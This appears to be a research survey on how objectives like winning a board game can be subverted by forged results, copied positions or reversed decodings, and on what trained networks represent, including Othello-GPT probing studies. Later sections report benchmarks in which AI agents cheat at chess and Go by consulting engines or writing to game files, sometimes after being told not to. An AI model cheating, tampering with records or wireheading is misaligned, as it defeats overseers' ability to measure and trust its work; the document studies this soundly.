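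A designer could also apply the condition from *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* to a mixture of honest and forged games, and check whether a latent stays natural as forgery becomes more common. The result fails this test over the move record and the screen, because its error rises from 0 to 1 bit as the share of forged losses grows. This gives the designer a useful warning before any forgery takes place. Unfortunately, *F* passes the same test over the two displays, whatever the share of forged games. The result passes over the move record and the spectator's notes, but only until the agent learns to forge notes.

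### The spare copy

"Reach a won position" is a well-defined objective. The rules of chess determine whether a position is won on any board, and a decoder that can read one wooden set can read another. But the objective is very easy to satisfy. The robot arm needs only three pieces, since White wins with a king and queen against a lone king from almost any arrangement. If the designer insists that the position must arise from legal moves, the arm can play both sides and checkmate Black in five moves in total, with 1. e4 f6 2. d4 g5 3. Qh5.

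Adding conditions to the objective makes a substitute game harder to arrange, but doesn't rule it out. The designer could require a human opponent, a clock and at least forty moves, but the agent could find a friendly opponent and arrange another game that meets every condition. Even a complete list of moves describes a type, which more than one game can match, so the objective has to name a token, meaning one particular game, such as the one that began on this table at three o'clock. The views differ in how easily they allow for this.

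On the causal view, nothing on the spare board can carry the result of the game the system lost, because the board has no connection with that game. ARC's refusal to count an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry as a strawberry suits this objective well.

Natural latents can also distinguish the two objectives, because each is a latent over different parts. The result of this game is a latent over things such as its move record and a spectator's notes. The spare board provides no information about any of these, so nobody could read the result from it. Whatever all won positions have in common would be a latent over a much larger collection of boards, diagrams and files. But to choose the parts for the narrower latent, the designer has to say which notes and which record belong to this game, and that takes the same information about times, places and connections as naming the token directly.

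The computational view works least well here. Merely placing three pieces on a board doesn't satisfy the chess version of the glider objective, which requires the world to run the rules for every move of a game. Playing the five moves above would fully satisfy it, but so would working through them in memory, which takes less effort than using the arm. QACI avoids this problem by making its pointers specify a time and a place for the data. It can refer to a particular token only because its definition includes physics as well as computation.

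The case is clear in Hart's sense. No arbiter would award White a point for a position on another board, and no chess player would need a ruling. A trained system may still not have learned this distinction. If every training game took place on the only board in the room, the training data would fit "win this game" and "get a won position onto a board" equally well.

A sceptic would ask whether anything in the system's model matches the designer's idea of one game as a separate event. Wentworth's best example of a term that refers to something outside anyone's model is "tree", which names a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Recurrence helps a designer refer to won positions in general, but not to a game that happened once. The moves, notes and memories connected with that game may still form a pattern of their own.

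### The new code

In the remaining case, the agent replaces the decoder *d* and leaves the physical state *s*, on the table or in the file, unchanged. The worth of *s* is *u*(*d*(*s*)), so if the objective allows any decoder, the lost position is worth as much as a won one, and so is any other object, such as a cup of tea. An objective that doesn't fix the decoder at all is hardly an objective. Wentworth similarly compares an AI system trying to learn someone's values without any notion of the variables those values depend on to one trying to learn to imitate a text-search program without access to any text.

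The answer therefore depends on which decoders the designer allows. The easiest kind to exclude is a one-off entry, such as "this exact arrangement of pieces means that White has won", which has no reading for the positions that would have followed if Black had moved differently. Chalmers excludes the rock that plays chess for this reason. A rule against one-off entries excludes no useful notation, because no useful notation works for only one position.

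A code that reverses every result, so that a loss reads as "win" and a win reads as "loss", is much harder to exclude. Anyone who knows the code can recover the result exactly, so the uncertainty about *S* given the reading is zero. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, two natural latents over the same parts are equivalent when each determines the other, whatever their values are called, so the reversed result is the same natural latent as the ordinary one. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform also does not depend on whether a lit lamp means mate or no mate. A preference for simple decoders helps little, because reversing the result takes only one more instruction.

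The two codes are distinguished by how people use the results. When White wins a game, White gets the point and perhaps the prize. The designer can tie the label to this practice by asking for "the value after which the organisers credit White", and a reversed code would then be factually wrong. But the agent can interfere with prizes too, so the designer has to choose what evidence about the practice to rely on, as with the displays.

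*Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes tracking human concepts as facts about how people think from connecting one's own goals to the structure those concepts refer to. A system that pursues people's values has to do the second. An agent that has adopted a reversed code may know exactly which games people call wins, and could answer every question about them correctly while aiming at the others. A commenter on the post remarked that using the theory in this way seemed to lead back to the familiar problems of deception and wireheading (an agent's interfering with its own reward) unless one is careful. That seems right, since the theorems concern what an agent's variables contain and don't determine which of them the agent pursues.

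The colour swap described earlier exchanges White and Black and reflects the board. It is subtler because it is short and keeps every legal move legal. If the objective is only "White has given checkmate", a system playing White could satisfy it under the swap by losing.

The designer could require the code to translate the starting position correctly, which this one doesn't do. The designer could also change the objective to "the side whose moves this system makes has won". Under the colour swap, the system's pieces become black, and Black has lost. The new wording works because it identifies the side by who moves its pieces, and the translation preserves that.

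A new code can be legitimate. Suppose the system had designed a compact notation before the game to save memory, used it for every game, and got the right result each time. Only the strictest causal rule would reject this notation. The looser rule would accept it, but that rule assumes we already know which reading is right. Fixing the code before the game also prevents the system from choosing one to suit the result. This protection is incomplete, because a reversed code adopted in advance would still be reversed. Because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the designer also needs to limit the decoder's complexity.

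On the view that people can complete the definition later, they can judge the compact notation when it appears. They would not need to deliberate about the lost position, because the existing rules already settle it, and a checkmated player cannot change those rules by announcing a new way to read the board. A cautious system of the kind Armstrong describes would also count the position as lost if it judged each plan by the least favourable reading, because the ordinary reading is one of the candidates.

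### Where the views part

The five views disagree about less than their descriptions suggest. None of them requires accepting that a typed word is checkmate, or that an ordinary scoreboard has no meaning for practical purposes.

The views disagree about whether history matters when two physical systems compute the same thing. ARC thinks it does, and would not call a perfect copy of a strawberry by that name. Under Kosoy and Appel's theory, a game the agent runs in memory is as real as one played on a wooden board. More information about the equipment would not settle this, since both sides could agree on every detail of how it works. The designer has to decide whether the task was about a particular event or a kind of event. Most scores are probably about a particular event, which favours the causal view.

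The views also disagree about whether the system can be wrong about a new code before anyone has ruled on it. If patterns in the world or existing practice already fix the answer, the system can investigate, and a panel that later approves the code may be mistaken. If nothing fixes it, as a sceptic or a believer in strong discretion would say, the system has nothing to investigate and should wait for a decision. The reversed code suggests that both sides are partly right. Any observer could discover what information a display carries, but people chose which value to call a win. They have already made that choice for chess, but not for most things that an AI system might invent.

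Depending on the view, the designer may also have to choose in advance which parts to observe, which causal routes to accept or how complex a decoder can be. The designer can postpone this choice only under the view that people can complete the definition later, and must keep the system from acting on a new encoding in the meantime.

In the table below, a verdict is "stated" if someone who holds the view has given it on a closely similar case, and "inferred" if it follows from their definitions or arguments.

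| View | Forged record | Spare copy | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms have meaning only within a model | Not a win, if there is a true result for the file to misstate (stated, about estimates and true values) | Not this game in the designer's model, but the system's model may contain nothing that matches "this game" (inferred) | Not a win under the designer's rule, but no fact outside the models makes that rule the right one (inferred) |
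| Patterns in the world fix the abstraction | A win if the observed parts are the two displays, and a loss if they are the moves and a spectator's notes (inferred) | Not this game, because the spare board provides no information about it (inferred) | A one-off code fails, but a reversed code is the same variable with its labels exchanged (inferred) |
| An encoding needs the right causal history | Not a win, because the agent typed it (stated, about faked camera views) | Not this game, because nothing connects the two boards (stated, about a copied strawberry) | Not a win, because the code doesn't turn each result into the right reading (inferred) |
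| The objective is about computations | Not a win, because typing a word doesn't run a game (inferred) | A success as soon as the agent plays through a won game, on a board or in memory (inferred) | A one-off code fails (stated, about rocks), but a colour swap passes unless the objective fixes the starting position or the player (inferred) |
| People can complete the definition later | Perhaps the official result, but a mistaken one (stated, about a scorer) | Not this game, by settled practice (inferred) | Not a win, by settled practice, though an honest new notation may need a ruling (inferred) |

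## What trained systems represent and what they act on

A system can aim at winning a game only if it tracks the game internally, but it may track the game and still aim at something else. Researchers have studied tracking and aiming separately, mostly with board games, where they know the correct value of every task variable after every move.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips any enemy discs it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each game was a string of up to 60 words, one for each square that players can fill, and the model learned to predict the next word. Its training data included no description of the board or the colours of the discs.

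After training on 20 million random Othello games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised the games. When Li and colleagues trained a model without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that decode a network's internal activations to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Slightly more complicated probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, but about 26% wrong on a network with random weights. The comparison with a random network is essential because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough decoder can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

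A probe can find information that the network never uses. So Li and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. When the network continued from those activations, it mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, worked out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. To get the disc's colour, a probe has to combine this with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this, for the same reason that no weighted sum of two switches shows whether they are in the same position. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues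 could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The network's predicted moves then contained 0.10 errors on average for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change.

In this case, the trained system's variables differ from the ones its designers would have written down. If a designer had mistaken the network's "mine" variable for "black" and rewarded the network for having more of those discs, the objective would have favoured Black on odd-numbered turns and White on even-numbered ones. The mistake is easy to correct once someone knows about it, but the first group of researchers missed it and a second group noticed it.

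The network also uses more than its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

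### What the network falls back on

A designer would want a network's representation of the board to do more than help it predict legal moves. If someone later trains the network to value certain positions, it should apply what it learns to positions, not to some other feature that happened to be useful for prediction.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test of whether a network relies on the board. Suppose we label every Othello board 0 or 1 by coin toss, show a network a few labelled games, and ask it to label others. There is no right answer for a board it hasn't seen. But different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on boards should give all those sequences the same label. It should also be able to give different boards different labels.

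A sequence of moves *x* is an encoding of a board, and we can write *d*(*x*) for the board it leads to. If *m*(*x*) is the label that the network gives, the two measures are

respecting boards = P[ *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *d*(*x*) = *d*(*x*′) ],

distinguishing boards = 1 − P[ *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *d*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*′) ],

where the probabilities are over pairs of sequences and many random sets of labels. Both measures are needed, because a network that labelled everything 0 would respect boards perfectly and distinguish none of them. The results below use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The untrained networks learned the labels from random starting weights, and the trained ones had first learned to predict moves from 20 million games.

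| Type of network | Respecting boards, untrained | Respecting boards, trained | Distinguishing boards, untrained | Distinguishing boards, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves did not change how well transformers, the type of network Othello-GPT is, respected boards, but it made them worse at distinguishing boards. The other types, which process a sequence one step at a time, became better at respecting boards but also worse at distinguishing them. All the trained networks were good at the original task, and their top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time.

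Vafa and colleagues think the networks partly group boards by which moves are legal next. Two boards can have many different discs and still allow the same moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. In every type of network, two boards with the same legal moves were more likely to get the same label than two boards with different legal moves.

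This matters for an objective about winning. An Othello game ends when neither player can move, so every finished board has the same empty set of legal moves. A network that grouped boards only by their legal moves would not distinguish a win for Black from a win for White. The real networks only tend to group boards this way. But one follow-up task was to say whether a board had more black or white discs, which is how Othello is scored, and the networks that did worse on the two measures tended to do worse on this task too.

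A transformer learned to predict simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force of gravity, its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can use a board for one task without relying on it for the next. They are also limited, because the networks were small and each had seen only one kind of data. A large language model might do better. The untrained transformer also scored higher than the trained one, so the measures must partly reflect how a type of network learns in general.

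### One position in several notations

Large language models receive the same chess position in several notations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the two most common. FEN is a single line of text that gives the pieces rank by rank, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. PGN is a list of the moves. A reader has to replay the game from the PGN to find the position, but can't use the FEN alone to recover the game or tell whether the position has already occurred twice.

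A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, so notation can affect it for reasons unrelated to chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) points out that the Qwen and Llama tokenizers merge an empty square at the end of a row with the line break, but keep a pawn there separate. Even so, a Qwen2.5 model with no extra chess training did about equally well with FEN, FEN with added spaces, and a diagram made of text characters. This is weak evidence that the model had one concept of a position, since a model that understood none of the three notations would also score about the same on all of them.

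*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found a difference between two ways of writing chess moves. People usually write Nf3 for a knight's move to f3, while chess engines use g1f3, which names the starting and ending squares. The paper's tentative explanation is that the models had seen much more of the usual notation in training. The result shows little about models that play well, because these models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress unless they were told which moves were legal.

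More recent models can cope with heavier disguises. In a well-known one, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit in a 3×3 magic square whose rows, columns and diagonals add up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe, much as Haugeland's domino game is peg solitaire. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on ordinary tic-tac-toe and several disguised versions, with 100 games of each against a perfect opponent. The models made good moves in every version, and one disguise, apparently the magic square, was easier than the original. But only Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the game as tic-tac-toe in its reasoning.

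A model can play one game well in several encodings without having a single concept that covers them, because it can work out each version from its rules. Whether it has that concept would matter if a designer told it to win at tic-tac-toe. It might not count a win at the number game if it hadn't recognised that game as tic-tac-toe, and if it had, it might count a win that the designer didn't intend to include.

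*MetaOthello* (2026) looks for a shared concept inside the network. It trained one model on ordinary Othello and on Iago, a version with the same rules but shuffled square names, then compared the linear probes that read the board in each version. Their average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) was about 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one set of probes to fit the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98. Some of that increase comes from the fitting itself, since the same procedure gave 0.68 for a random baseline.

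The model seems to store the board in the same arrangement for both versions, but along different directions. A decoder built for ordinary Othello would therefore output nonsense for a game of Iago without the rotation that maps one set of directions to the other. The researchers could calculate this rotation because they knew which squares matched across the two versions.

None of these experiments reproduces the hard case, in which a system has to judge for itself whether something new represents a win. The two versions of Othello were both in the training data. The disguised games come closer, but the rules of the number game define what counts as winning, so the player doesn't have to decide.

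### Why separately trained networks agree

If networks with different histories end up with the same variables, that supports the argument that patterns in the world fix an abstraction. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned very similar features of the board, and matching those features to the real board without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate.

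Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They think neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn for different purposes and from different data and media, such as images and text.

Critics object that the networks share more than a common reality. They learn from photographs and text that people produced, mostly about things of human size that people found interesting. They also have similar designs and training methods, and any of these similarities could produce agreement. The clearest examples of convergence are simple visual features such as edge detectors, which are close to the best possible way to summarise small patches of an image. There is less evidence of convergence on concepts such as "dog". Defenders can reply that agreement should spread as training data come to include satellite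 images, medical scans and protein structures. But people also designed the instruments that collect these data and chose where to point them, so the wider range of data would still have a common human source.

The Othello result doesn't help decide between these explanations, because all seven models learned from the same game. At present the critics' explanation seems enough to explain most of the evidence. It is also less of a problem for Wentworth and Lorell's theorems than for the broader hypothesis, because the theorems already assume that two agents make the same predictions about the same observations. Learning from the same data is one way for that to happen.

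The dispute matters less for scores than it would for a concept in physics, because people created scores and the training data contain many examples of their use. A network that learned only human habits would still learn what makes 1–0 a win in football. The explanations lead to different predictions about carriers that nobody has made yet, such as a new notation. People have no habits for using it, so shared data alone give no reason to expect two systems to read it the same way. The natural abstraction hypothesis would still predict that they could, if the notation were reliably connected to real games.

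### Winning with forbidden help

An agent that understands a game perfectly may still not play it as its designers intended. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current AI agents cheat in ten kinds of task, including board games.

In the board-game tasks, the agent has to win from 30 chess positions and 20 Go positions, all of which favour it. The opponent is a strong engine, Stockfish or KataGo, but the prompt describes it as another model's agent in a tournament meant to evaluate playing ability. The agent has an hour and can restart up to six times. The prompt encourages it to look through its working files, where it can find the address of an engine that ranks moves. No rule explicitly forbids using the engine, but Phan and colleagues argue that common sense does, just as a job interviewer doesn't have to list every way of cheating.

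They count it as cheating if the agent asks the opponent's engine or any outside engine for help, or writes directly to the game's or the opponent's files. Failed attempts count, but reading the files does not.

| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
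| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

The cheating rates depend on the task and on the software that runs the model, so they don't measure a fixed trait. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but cheated in every episode of several other tasks. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developers' own agent programs with a general one, the rate in board games rose from 25% to 57.5% for Astra and fell by more than half for Kimi K3.

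The benchmark figures in the table provide very little evidence about how often agents forge results or alter records. Engine help and writing to files share one label, with no separate figures. Most of the other tasks are mainly about reading something off limits, such as a rival's essay or a hidden answer key. Some also count attempts to manipulate the scoring, but these aren't reported separately either.

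An agent that wins with an engine's help has really won on the board. Every move was legal, and the file accurately records a won position, unlike in the three test cases of the forged record, the spare copy and the new code. But the result no longer supports an inference about the agent's own ability. The agent hasn't tampered with anything if the task variable is the result of the game. If the variable is instead how well the agent plays, the result is only a measurement of it, and using an engine changes that measurement without changing the ability. The tournament prompt mentions both variables, giving winning as the agent's goal and evaluating how well it plays as the tournament's purpose.

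### One sentence of the prompt

Phan and colleagues also repeated another group's chess test, separate from their own chess task, in which an agent played Stockfish and could consult an engine. The original prompt described the test as a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. They changed only that sentence, so that it referred to the agent's chess ability "with other players". In 20 games with each version, Astra's cheating fell from 18 games (90%) to 3 (15%), and Fable 5.1's fell from 6 games (30%) to none.

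Their explanation is that no language model can beat the best engines by its own play, so the original prompt leaves an agent unsure what the task is. Someone asked to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think that any software was allowed. But the new sentence also made the goal sound easier, which may have given the agent less reason to cheat even if it understood the rule equally well in both versions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

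In another experiment, Phan and colleagues made the rule clearer without making the goal easier. They added a line to their prompts telling the agent either to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or not to cheat. Chess was the only board game they tested this way. Astra and Fable 5.1 never cheated with either reminder. Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 27% of games when told to do its own work and 20% when told not to cheat, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 73% and 87%.

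### Putting a price on honest help

In those games, a losing agent could only cheat or keep losing. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, gave agents a legitimate way to get help and varied how much they had to give up for it. They studied three older models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, in chess and in tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board with four in a row to win.

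In the tic-tac-toe version, the agent scores 10 points for a win and −1 for a draw or a loss. It first plays a practice game and loses, because its opponent plays perfectly and moves first. In the official game it can ask for an optimal move as often as it likes, but each hint deducts a fixed number of points. If one hint is enough to win, the agent ends with 3 points when a hint deducts 7, and with −1 when a hint deducts 11, the same as losing without a hint.

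Kroiz and colleagues ran each model 20 times at each price. They stopped a run as soon as the agent asked for a hint, and recorded whether a hint or an attempt to cheat came first. Their measure is

hints ÷ (hints + attempts to cheat).

In both games, this share fell roughly in a straight line as the price rose for all three models, and it was close to zero at a price of 11. GPT-5 was the most likely to take the hint, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat. With only 20 runs, a model with a 50% chance of taking the hint could easily take it in anywhere from 30% to 70% of them, so the trend is more reliable than any single point.

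We would not expect this trend from an agent that wanted only points. A cheat that works and goes unnoticed is worth 10 points, while an honest win with one hint is worth 10 − *h*, where *h* is the number of points the hint deducts. Cheating would then be better whenever *h* is above zero. Suppose instead that the agent treats cheating as if it carried a penalty of *c* points. It then prefers the hint whenever *h* is less than *c*. If *c* varied from run to run, and was about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 11, the share of hints would fall in a straight line as *h* rose. The penalty could represent a dislike of cheating, a fear of getting caught, or doubt about whether the cheat would work. Kroiz and colleagues say only that the models seem to weigh drawbacks and benefits, and don't claim to know which ones.

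The measure also leaves out runs in which the agent neither took a hint nor cheated. If an agent cheated in 2 runs out of 20 and honestly lost the other 18, its share of hints would be zero, the same as if it had cheated in all 20. A share near zero at a price of 11 therefore doesn't show that most agents cheated. When Kroiz and colleagues removed the hints, models cheated either almost never or almost always.

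Three weaker models (o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS) often took hints even when a hint deducted 11 points and so could not improve their score. Their choices show little about what they were aiming at, since they may not have understood the scoring.

### A wrong target, an unclear rule or a broken one

An agent that cheats at chess may have the wrong target, such as the recorded result instead of a fair win. It may also represent the task's rules incorrectly, or represent them correctly but give more weight to something else. These explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence favours different explanations for different models.

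Much of the cheating at chess by Astra and Fable 5.1 looks like a response to an unclear instruction, because a short reminder stopped it. But a reminder can also work by suggesting that someone is checking. The results are the same whether an agent has learned what the designer meant or only that this designer objects to cheating.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its chess games after being explicitly told not to, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation of its behavior. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs because this would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened them in its next action. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested also cheated slightly more often than the others, in 75% of episodes compared with 62%.

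GPT-5 is harder to classify. Kroiz and colleagues restarted it 200 times from the point where it had just lost the practice game, and it cheated 43 times. One summary of its reasoning reads, "It feels like cheating, even though the instructions don't directly forbid it". A few others mention the possibility that finding a loophole is the real puzzle. The summaries therefore include both the likely rule and a reason to doubt it. Expressing ethical concerns made no detectable difference to whether it cheated, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The summaries may also leave out or distort what led to the decision.

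None of this suggests that the agents failed to represent the game or its result. An agent that can tell a fair win from an unfair one represents the distinction its designer cares about, but its tendency to act on that distinction is too weak. This is a different problem from Othello-GPT's tendency to group boards by their legal moves, and a better decoder would not solve it.

It is still unclear whether any of these agents has the wrong target. Turner's distinction between wanting reward and finding an unintended way to earn it applies here, because both can lead an agent to use the engine. An agent that wants to win on the board and doesn't care how would ask the engine for moves but gain nothing from falsifying the record. An agent that wants the recorded result would use whichever method was easier. Separate rates for engine help and altered files would therefore be more informative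 than the combined rate. A better experiment would give some agents access only to an engine and others only to the record, with the same explicit rule against using the engine or altering the record.
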